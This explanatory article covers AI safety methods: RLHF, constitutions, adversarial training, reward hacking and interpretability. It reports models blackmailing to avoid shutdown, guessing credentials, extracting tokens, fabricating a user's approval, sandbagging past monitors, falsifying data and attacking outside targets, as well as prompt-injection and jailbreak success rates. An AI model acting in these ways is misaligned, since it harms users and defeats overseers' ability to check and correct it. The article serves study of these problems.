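# How AI Labs Try to Make Safety Keep Up with Model Performance, and Where Their Measures Fall Short

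## What the gap between performance and safety means

The gap between performance and safety is the difference between what a language model can do and how well its developer can prevent the harm it could do, or show that the harm is unlikely. A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict and produce text, and most current ones can also use tools such as a web browser. To keep their models safe, the companies that build the strongest ones, usually called labs, train them to behave safely, test them before release, publish documents about them, hold some back and put filters around the rest. All of this work has improved, but on some measures the models have improved much faster.

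### How developers make and release a model

Work on a model starts with pretraining. The developer collects an enormous body of text, cuts it into tokens (words or parts of words) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, the penalty is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* nears zero. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the average penalty. Predicting that much text well requires knowledge of grammar, facts and program code, and a fair amount of reasoning, so the model acquires them. But the penalty doesn't depend on whether the output is honest or harmless, and a model that has only been pretrained continues any text much as its training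 data would.

Post-training turns this into something people can use as an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the software adjusts it towards outputs that score well. The score can come from people, as in the common method of reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the model learns from human evaluators' ratings of its outputs. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls this method well established but warns that the ratings can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete. The score can also come from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs or a sum comes out right. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs reasoning tests, argues in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that current reasoning models can automate work in any field where such an exact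 check exists and the model already has enough background knowledge. Probably one reason capability can advance faster than safety is that nobody has an exact check for whether a model did what the user meant and harmed no one.

The lab then tests what the model can do and how it behaves, and decides whether and how to release it. It usually publishes a system card, a document about the model's capabilities, safety tests and release decision. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card for two OpenAI models, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses use inside the company, biological and cyber threats, AI self-improvement, safeguards and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its training taught it to refuse.

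Labs tend to release models in steps. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model it launched in September 2026, a limited set of organisations got access on the first day, and paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers were to follow over the coming days. A lab's own staff can be using a model well before its release, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. Some developers instead publish a model's weights for anyone to download, after which they no longer control how people use or modify it.

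Many people now use language models as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code runner. The software around the model, called a harness, runs its commands, passes it the results of each step and determines what it can remember from one step to the next. When a chatbot goes wrong, it produces bad text that a person may still ignore, but an agent may have deleted files before anyone notices the mistake.

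### Capability is one thing, safety another

Capability is what a model can do at its best, and performance tests measure it. Safety is about the harm that results from the model's use, which depends on how the model behaves, who has access to it and what protections surround it. Alignment is how closely the model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend, so it is only one part of safety.

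A single model can do well on capability and badly on alignment. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but also finds it extremely hard to work out what the user wanted, and calls it "pretty misaligned". The same article quotes a more favorable result from the research firm SemiAnalysis. On the alignment part of a test of professional work, the model scored 37.6%, four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks in which it asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data. The two findings are compatible because a model can ask permission in an insurance task and still do more than it was asked to in a coding task. There is no agreed measure that combines these results.

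Capability is easier to score, and ARC-AGI-3 shows how fast it can improve. The test gives a model a series of small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, without instructions or a stated goal. The model must work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how few moves it needs compared with people. Humans can solve every game, but *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. Two of that spring's strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%.

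That last figure needs a qualification, because the foundation now runs the test in two harnesses, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The other harness, the "provider adapter", uses the model developer's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives both results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

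| OpenAI model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.8% | no score |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Only scores within one column are comparable. The news site TNW pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the widely shared contrast between 7.8% and 99.9% mixed the two setups, a mistake TNW had also made in its launch coverage. Still, scores in the standard column rose from 7.8% to 70.3% in about four months.

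ARC Prize does not treat a perfect score as proof of general intelligence, and it stresses that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of the world. Training on a test can also inflate scores. ARC Prize believes that leading models were trained on data from its two earlier tests, partly because Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' number code for colours in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned the code.

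The difference between scores in the standard and adapted setups may matter more for safety work than the top score. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best result in the standard setup at full effort. A lab that tests for dangerous abilities only in a standard setup could therefore underestimate, by a wide margin, what the model can do for a customer with a better one.

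### Misuse by people, misalignment in the model

According to Bengio and colleagues, technical safeguards serve to prevent misuse and to prevent malfunctions or limit their damage. In misuse, a person wants something harmful and the model helps. Malfunctions range from a wrong date in a history answer to misaligned behaviour, where the model does something that neither its developer nor its user intended, such as bypassing an access control to finish a task.

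Misuse by people and misbehavior by the model call for different protections. Refusal training and account bans work against a person with bad intentions, but they do little when an honest user assigns an ordinary task and the model exceeds its permissions. Isolating the model from other systems and monitoring its actions help in that case. Solving one problem doesn't solve the other, since a model that did exactly what every user asked would be ideal for misuse. Prompt injection falls between the two. An outsider hides instructions in, say, a web page, and an agent working for someone else reads and follows them. The user meant no harm, and the model did follow instructions, but they were the outsider's rather than the user's.

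### Why a stronger model needs stronger safeguards

Suppose a model takes a damaging step that nobody asked for in one task out of every 100,000, and its successor does so at exactly the same rate. The older model could at worst wreck a folder of files. The newer one can break into other companies' computers. By any count of misbehaviour the two are equally safe, which shows what such a count leaves out. Expected harm is roughly

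number of tasks × rate of harmful actions × average damage per harmful action,

and capability pushes up the last term. It tends to push up the first as well, because people give more work to a model that does it well. If the rate halves while the average damage grows tenfold, expected harm is five times what it was, even with no increase in use.

OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra follows this logic. The company found Astra better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. OpenAI still strengthened the protections. Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework, its published policy for matching safeguards to capabilities. A model at that level, given suitable tools, needs no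 step-by-step human help to discover flaws that nobody knew about and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems. OpenAI says the added protections cover harmful cyber actions from both misuse and misalignment.

The same reasoning applies where nobody has seen any harm yet. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put stronger safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. When the possible damage is that large, it is sensible to add safeguards unless tests can rule out the danger, rather than wait for proof of it.

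Greater capability may also make models safer, since a model that understands its instructions better should overstep them less, and there is some evidence for this. In response to an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards of the released product, and GPT-6 Astra in none. But zero failures in a test don't rule out failures in use. If a model passes *n* independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the 95% confidence level. A model with 300 clean runs could therefore still have a failure rate of 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures over a million real tasks. This calculation also assumes that the model behaves in use as it does in the test.

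Greater capability can also make a model harder to check. Labs monitor models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what appears in this reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall.

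### The measures, and the people they depend on

Many safeguards are what people in the field call sociotechnical, meaning that they depend on people, organisations and rules as well as on software. Consider a filter that scores each request for how likely it is to seek help with a weapon, and blocks those above a threshold. Suppose that 100 of the million requests that arrive in a day are dangerous. With a low threshold, the filter might catch 95 of them but also block 20,000 harmless questions from chemistry students and nurses. With a higher one, it might catch 70 and block 500 harmless questions. These numbers are invented, but every real filter involves a trade-off like this, and somebody has to decide where to set the threshold. Somebody also has to review the filter's mistakes, or it will keep missing new wording that attackers come up with. If the reviews show that it misses too much,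 the finding changes nothing unless someone with the authority to stop the release hears of it and uses that authority.

Along the path from training to use, the main measures work as follows.

- Alignment training takes a pretrained model, along with examples and ratings of good behaviour, and yields a model that follows instructions and refuses some requests.
- Interpretability research starts from activations, the numbers inside a model while it processes text, and tries to produce an account of what the model represents and why it acts as it does.
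- In pre-release testing, testers put the model through tasks and attacks and get back scores and transcripts.
- A release decision takes those results and the lab's safety framework and settles who gets the model and when, which may be selected customers first, everyone later, or nobody.
- A system card turns the test results, the safeguards and the release decision into a public document.
- A transparency note, chiefly a Microsoft format, takes what the company knows about a finished AI service and gives customers a description of its purpose, workings and failures.
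- When a lab publishes an evaluation, its test tasks and scoring code go out, and results from independent researchers can come back.
- Provenance tools take content that a model has produced and add a watermark or a signed record, so that someone who comes across it later can check its origin.

No lab relies on one of these safeguards alone. Bengio and colleagues call layering them defence in depth. If one layer fails, another may hold. How much the layers add depends on whether they fail independently. Three filters that each miss one attack in ten will together let through one in a thousand if their failures are independent. If all three miss the same attacks, they will let through one in ten, the same as a single filter.

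### Three questions about the gap

"Is the model safe?" is too broad a question for assessing measures as different as a training method and a public document, so it helps to ask three narrower questions.

Training most directly affects how often a model behaves in harmful or unintended ways. OpenAI's comparisons suggest that GPT-6 Astra does so less often than the previous model.

A rate may fall without anyone being able to show it, and a test may show a fall that does not appear in real use. Testing, interpretability and published documents can all help establish whether a rate has fallen. Astra's record on this evidence is more mixed, because the favourable numbers come from its developer and the model's written reasoning has become a less reliable guide to what it is doing.

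Are the protections in place before anyone, including the lab's own staff, uses the model? OpenAI's check before internal use matters for this reason, as do the checks before public release. Timing is important because models improve quickly. On the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in the eight weeks between early July and early September 2026. A lab that needs half a year to build and test a safeguard may finish it after customers have already moved to a newer model.

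## Training models to behave as intended

Unlike most safety measures, training changes the model itself. Developers can't write their intentions directly into the weights, so the model's behavior depends heavily on where the scores used in training come from and what they fail to measure.

### Learning from human feedback

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the method that later ones modify. The researchers used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. For each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's own answers. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

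From these pairs the researchers fitted a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, *r*. The penalty for each pair is

−log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected)), where σ(*d*) = 1/(1 + e^−*d*).

The function σ turns a difference in reward into a predicted probability. Suppose one answer scores 2.3 and another 1.3. The difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is 0.73, so the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a contractor will prefer the first answer. If the contractor did prefer it, the penalty is 0.31. If not, the penalty is 1.31, and fitting moves the two scores closer together. Adding ten to every score would not change the predictions, because they depend only on the differences between scores. A high reward therefore means that people would probably choose this answer over another, which doesn't guarantee that the answer is good.

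In the last step the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to increase

*r*(prompt, answer) − β log(*p*(answer) / *p*₀(answer)).

Here *p* is the probability that the model now gives the answer, *p*₀ is the probability before this stage began, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. If the model has become 20 times as likely to give some answer, the logarithm is about 3.0, so with β at 0.1 that answer needs an extra 0.3 in reward to offset the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate. With a very small β, training would concentrate on whatever the reward model scores highest, including text it overrates.

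Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred answers from a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's weights to those of the full-size GPT-3. When a task required the model to stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. It showed no significant improvement on tests of bias.

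But the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and reward models were 69.6% accurate at predicting the choices of contractors whose ratings were not in their training data. The training target was therefore a rough estimate of what a few dozen people liked. Raters can also judge only what they see. A model's report that all the tests passed looks equally good to them whether or not the model ran the tests, which matters much more for an agent than for a chatbot.

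### Judging against a written document

Labs still collect human preferences, but they now base much of the training signal on written documents. Anthropic uses an AI judge to score answers against a constitution, a document describing how its Claude models should behave. The scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which otherwise works as before. The judge can score far more answers than people can, and outsiders can read the standard it applies. But it can also misinterpret the constitution, and training then reinforces the mistake.

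Anthropic's earlier constitution for Claude concentrated on explicit principles and guardrails, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). The current one, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), relies more on judgement and describes the character Claude should have. Anthropic expects that explaining its reasons will make Claude more likely to learn good values in training, though it accepts that Claude's outputs may not always match the document.

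OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. In 2024 the company introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a reasoning model to think about a written policy before it answers. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) used a similar technique on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI.

1. They trained the model on synthetic documents describing a constitution's rules.
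2. They put the constitution in the model's instructions and asked it to consider the rules while reasoning through questions.
3. They discarded any answers or reasoning that broke the rules and trained the model on the rest, this time with the constitution removed from the instructions. The model thus learned to reason from rules it could no longer see.
4. They ran 60 steps of reinforcement learning in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored answers against the constitution.

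In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, used deliberative alignment to train models against scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developer didn't intend. Khursheed and colleagues cite that work as evidence that the effects of such training can last, since further reinforcement learning for capability weakened them only slightly.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative figures on what to put in the training data. Anthropic had found that Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this mainly to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tool use. They then tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of trials across three such dilemmas.

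Training on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the sample answers also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more data to about 1%. A different dataset, in which a user faces the ethical problem and the assistant gives advice, did equally well with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. The model trained on it also did best on a separate, broader audit of misbehaviour. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and improvements of this kind survived later reinforcement learning.

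Giving models reasons for rules seems to help, although the evidence is mixed. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which documents about intended behaviour they trained on beforehand. Khursheed and colleagues compared constitutions that gave no reason for their rules, an appeal to authority, or a reason based on American interests, and the choice made little difference. But they tested only one small model, with a single training run per constitution, and "America's lead in AI" is an odd reason for a rule against harm. Their result justifies caution about explanations in general, but it doesn't show that good ones don't work.

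### Training against automated attackers

A constitution describes how a model should behave, but it can't cover every trick an attacker will try. Adversarial training generates many of these attacks so that the model can learn to resist them. At OpenAI, an AI agent called GPT-Red writes the attacks. The model must also learn to keep completing legitimate work, because a model that refused to open any web page would resist every prompt injection but be useless.

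OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to prompt injection through web pages and other third-party content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The failure rate therefore fell roughly eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. But attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts would be about 88%.

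This test comes from the same GPT-Red programme as the training, so Astra may partly have learned to resist GPT-Red's particular style of attack. Tests with other attackers reduce that concern. The security company Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also improved against jailbreaking attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training. The improvement therefore looks real, but the remaining risk depends heavily on who is attacking and how many attempts they make.

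Anthropic's figures show similar progress, though one safeguard against misuse weakened protection against prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model, with stricter safeguards on Fable. It reports that an attacker tuned to the test cases succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts (0.07%) to hijack Fable 5.1 as it operated a computer, compared with 2.50% for Fable 5. In a browser test without extra protections, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded. Of those, 21 came after Fable's safeguards had handed the session to an older Claude model with weaker training against injection, as they do when a request touches on a sensitive subject such as cybersecurity. With Anthropic's strongest protections switched on, none of the browser attacks worked.

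### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes throughout training, from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of reinforcement learning. It doesn't say how much each change contributed, but the difference in behaviour between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol can be checked.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get round a reviewer that has blocked its command | 5% | 0% |
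| Works around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Causes a harmful or unauthorised outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with instructions on when to ask the user first | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Draws a serious misbehaviour flag in a simulation of internal coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The test in the last row is the closest to ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had both models write a new one. A language model simulated the tools' responses. Another rated every result on a scale from 0 to 4, where level 3 means something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged Astra 34 times at level 3 and Sol 73 times. If the flags are roughly independent, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the true reduction is probably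 between 30% and 70%.

In one of the 34 flagged cases, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Without asking permission, Astra extracted a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Astra was flagged for searching for credentials more often than Sol, against the general trend.

The headline figure may overstate Astra's improvement, for two reasons. First, OpenAI identified misbehaviour by having a monitor judge the model's chain of thought, and Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information, so some of the fall could be due to the monitor missing more misbehaviour. Second, the baseline was GPT-5.6, which OpenAI's system card reported had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended, so part of Astra's gain may only reverse that decline.

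### Reward hacking

All of these methods reinforce whatever scores well. A model reward hacks when it earns a high score without doing what the task's designer wanted. Anthropic describes the broader problem, specification gaming, as satisfying the letter of the training but not its spirit. A mistake in the task can cause this even when the learning algorithm works correctly.

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 documents such a mistake. In part of its training, the model used simulated desktops and earned a reward for completing tasks. A small fraction of these tasks opened on a login screen but gave the model no username or password. The model should have said so and stopped. But some of the systems accepted common credentials such as "admin" and "admin123", so the model could guess them, finish the task and earn the reward.

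Reinforcement learning can teach a model to guess a missing password instead of reporting the problem. Suppose the model attempts such a task eight times. In six attempts it reports that the password is missing and scores 0, and in two it guesses correctly and scores 1, so the average score is 0.25. Common reinforcement learning algorithms make an attempt's behaviour more or less likely depending on how far its score is above or below the average. Guessing therefore gets +0.75 and honest reporting gets −0.25. After enough rounds of training, the model rarely reports the missing password.

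Anthropic noticed the problem fairly early in the training run, when staff reviewed transcripts by hand. In the more extreme cases during training, models had created new access keys to get past the login. To find out whether the behavior had spread, staff built a test from other desktop environments without the flaw. Mythos 5.1 tried to guess credentials in every trial, and in about 20% it also tampered more seriously with the environment. Every other released Claude model in the comparison also guessed in every trial, so the test can't show how much this training run contributed to the behavior.

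A wider audit found that around half of the computer-use environments either rewarded hacking or made it possible. On new tasks designed to detect hacks of this kind, Mythos 5.1 hacked about 15% of the time. Anthropic temporarily removed the affected environments from future runs and added others that discourage hacking, but these repairs came too late for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said its staff had missed the flaws because they checked the environments using older models that couldn't find the hacks, and didn't recheck the old environments after improving the checks. They now give the checking models much more computing time, which lets weaker models find more of the hacks that a stronger one would discover.

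According to the same system card, Mythos 5.1 cheated and was rewarded for it in about 0.06% of training episodes in a large family of coding environments, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. But in the environments it shared with recent models, it attempted to cheat in roughly a fifth of episodes. The rate of rewarded cheating is low in large part because graders withhold the reward, so it is weaker evidence of whether the model tries to cheat.

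Reward hacking also occurs in other developers' models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on identical tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had gone through reinforcement learning, hacked substantially more than DeepSeek-V3. A very small amount of bad data may be enough to start the behavior. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) gave open models number puzzles in an environment that records separately whether the tests pass and whether the mathematics is right. When 1% of the fine-tuning examples contained reward hacking, the models learned to do it, and later reinforcement learning amplified it and spread it to other kinds of task.

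Khursheed and colleagues tested whether a good constitution protects a model from a bad reward by rewarding their constitution-trained models for breaking the rules. In one experiment, they rewarded harmful answers whenever the request was phrased as a mathematics problem. The original gpt-oss-20b went from 8% harmful answers to 82% in 60 training steps. The constitution-trained models had reached 60% by then and roughly caught up after 120 steps. In 92% of their harmful answers, they reasoned that the rules did not apply, for example by calling a shiv "just a small weapon". A second experiment rewarded hacking on coding tasks. The constitution-trained models still learned to hack, but on unrelated text tasks they hacked about half as often as the original.

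This setup was deliberately hostile, and real training rewards bad behaviour far less consistently. Still, the result suggests that labs have to fix faulty tasks and can't count on values training to make up for them. Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

### Intended behaviour or pleasing the grader

Reward hacking leads to the main objection to this approach, which is that training may produce a model that does whatever it expects its grader to reward rather than what its developer intended. OpenAI calls this reward-seeking and compares it to an image classifier that appears to detect disease but has learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray.

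A model could learn to do what the developer intends or to do whatever the grader scores highly. Where the grader scores as the developer would, both kinds of model behave identically and earn the same reward, so training does not favour the first. The second earns more in the occasional cases where the grader is wrong, as with the login screens.

The labs reply that their models also improve on tests that differ from the training. OpenAI built the first two tests in the table after Astra had finished training. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise users, and it stopped blackmailing engineers. A model that had only memorised what particular graders liked should not improve in this way.

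Training can also improve a model's behavior only in situations similar to those it was trained on. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling its blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate on that test was near zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas. The Decoder reports a similar result from an earlier Anthropic experiment, in which a model that had learned to reward hack tried to sabotage safety research. Human-feedback training then made the model appear aligned in chat, but it remained misaligned when programming. Researchers also keep finding new failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

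The reply therefore answers the concern about memorisation, but it is weaker against a more general form of reward-seeking. A model that works out what a grader would reward in each new situation will also do well on unfamiliar tests, since those are graded too, and it has an incentive to behave well whenever it recognises a test. Apollo Research faced this problem when it tested Astra, which falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Because Astra's reasoning so often mentioned being tested and the testing period was short, Apollo concluded that such low rates were not substantial evidence either way.

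Tests by outside groups are useful because the developer's training is less likely to have anticipated them. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra very hard simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Training had evidently made Astra follow stated limits far more reliably than implied ones. Astra also often suspected that the exercise was simulated, so the institute can't yet say whether it would attack a real project.

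Monitoring real use partly avoids the problem of models recognising tests. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, it found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. In one case, a safety check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation the user had never written. Anthropic judged that in such cases the model was trying to finish the task and had no goal of its own, which is consistent with training that rewarded it for finishing tasks.

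## Interpretability: examining a model's internal workings

Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1 had no goal of its own when it invented a user's approval. Outputs are weak evidence for a claim like this about why a model acted, because a model that is only trying to please a grader can produce the same text. The reasoning a model writes out helps, but it is also output and can leave out the part that matters. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1, when told to, could carry out a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. In one setup, the model's reasoning was switched off and it was limited to one short sentence per turn, which leaves almost nothing to read for a monitor that relies on written reasoning. The model still completed the side task in about half of its attempts.

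Interpretability researchers study a model's activations. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and at each layer the activations are a list of thousands of numbers for every token. Any information the model has extracted from the text has to pass through these numbers to affect the next word. But a single number rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise.

### Linear probes

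A linear probe checks activations for one chosen piece of information. It relies on the observation that models often represent a concept as a direction, so that activations shift the same way whenever the concept is present. To find the direction, researchers can record the activations on two matched prompts, only one of which involves the concept, and subtract. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic did this for awareness of being graded. One prompt was "The Assistant is writing code:" and the other added that the Assistant was in a training episode and would be graded. If *v* is the difference between the two and *x* is a new activation, measured from the average activation, the probe's score is

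cos(*x*, *v*) = *x*·*v* / (‖*x*‖ ‖*v*‖).

The score is 1 if *x* points the same way as *v* and 0 if the two are unrelated. Researchers with many labelled examples can instead fit the direction that best separates the examples by label, then test it on examples they held back.

A probe that scores well shows that the information is present, but the model may not be using it. To test whether it is, researchers steer the model by adding or subtracting *v* while it runs and see whether its behaviour changes. Steering in almost any direction can change behaviour a little, so for comparison Anthropic also steers with directions that should mean nothing, such as the difference between "The train arrived at the station." and "The train left the station." A direction can also have effects that its label doesn't suggest. Aranguri and Bloom found that one of Anthropic's directions for awareness of testing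 may also make the model friendlier and more conversational.

Probes take very little compute, and Anthropic ran them on every transcript during most of Mythos 5's post-training. They covered dishonesty, reward hacking, emotions and awareness of being tested. Software built on Claude grouped and filtered the highest-scoring transcripts, and staff read the most concerning ones. The company fixed some training problems it found this way but never used probe scores as a training signal, which makes sense because a model rewarded for low scores might learn to evade the probe. A probe's label is only a rough guide to what it detects. For example, a probe for "feeling bored" flagged a transcript in which the model had used a reference solution from the project's history without telling the user in its report.

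### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder tries to extract a whole vocabulary of concepts from activations without any labels. It encodes an activation *x* as a much longer list of features *f*, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

*f* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*), *x̂* = *Df* + *c*.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *D* and *c* to minimise

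‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ|*f*ᵢ|,

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on the size of the features. Suppose that switching on a feature at strength 2 would reduce the squared error by 0.5. With λ at 0.1 the penalty is 0.2, so the feature is worth using. With λ at 0.3 the penalty is 0.6, and training pushes the feature towards zero. Nearly all features are therefore zero on any given token, which makes the few active ones easier to interpret.

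Researchers, or another language model, label each feature by looking at the text that activates it most. They can check a label by testing whether it predicts the feature's activity on new text, or by turning the feature up and seeing how the model's output changes. When Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge.

Accurate feature labels don't show how much an autoencoder missed. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations (*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024). When they replaced the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The reconstruction error may look small, but it contains a lot of the information GPT-4 uses to predict text.

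Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that the information sparse autoencoders lose matters in practice. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompt missing from its training data. Probes restricted to autoencoder features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, and training the autoencoders on chat data closed only part of the gap. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

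That comparison favours probes in one respect, because it supplied labelled examples of what to look for, and autoencoders are attractive mainly because they need none. But autoencoders have also missed things when used without labelled examples. Anthropic tried to measure Mythos 5's awareness of graders with sparse autoencoders and couldn't. It suspects that the autoencoders had no suitable features or that its method of labelling features was inadequate, perhaps because "this is what my grader wants" combines several simpler concepts. Work on autoencoders continues, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes early experiments with a "turn-averaged" version.

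### Attribution graphs

Features show what a model represents at one point. An attribution graph traces how some features lead to others and finally to an output.

1. Researchers run the model on a single prompt and record which features are active at each token and layer.
2. They hold fixed which earlier tokens the model draws on at each step. The influence of one feature on another is then roughly its strength multiplied by the weight of the connection. A feature at strength 2 with a connection of 0.4 contributes 0.8.
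3. Starting from the output, they trace the contributions backwards and discard the weak ones.
4. Whatever the features fail to rebuild goes into the graph as an error term that nobody can interpret.

To check a graph, researchers change a feature and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Haiku this way in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". The researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

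A more recent case concerns honesty. Testers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a code execution tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The graph showed that it had already computed the answer while reading the question, and that a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92" that came from the tool's result. Without the graph, a reader might think the model had checked the tool's answer and decided to conceal the error.

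### Natural language autoencoders

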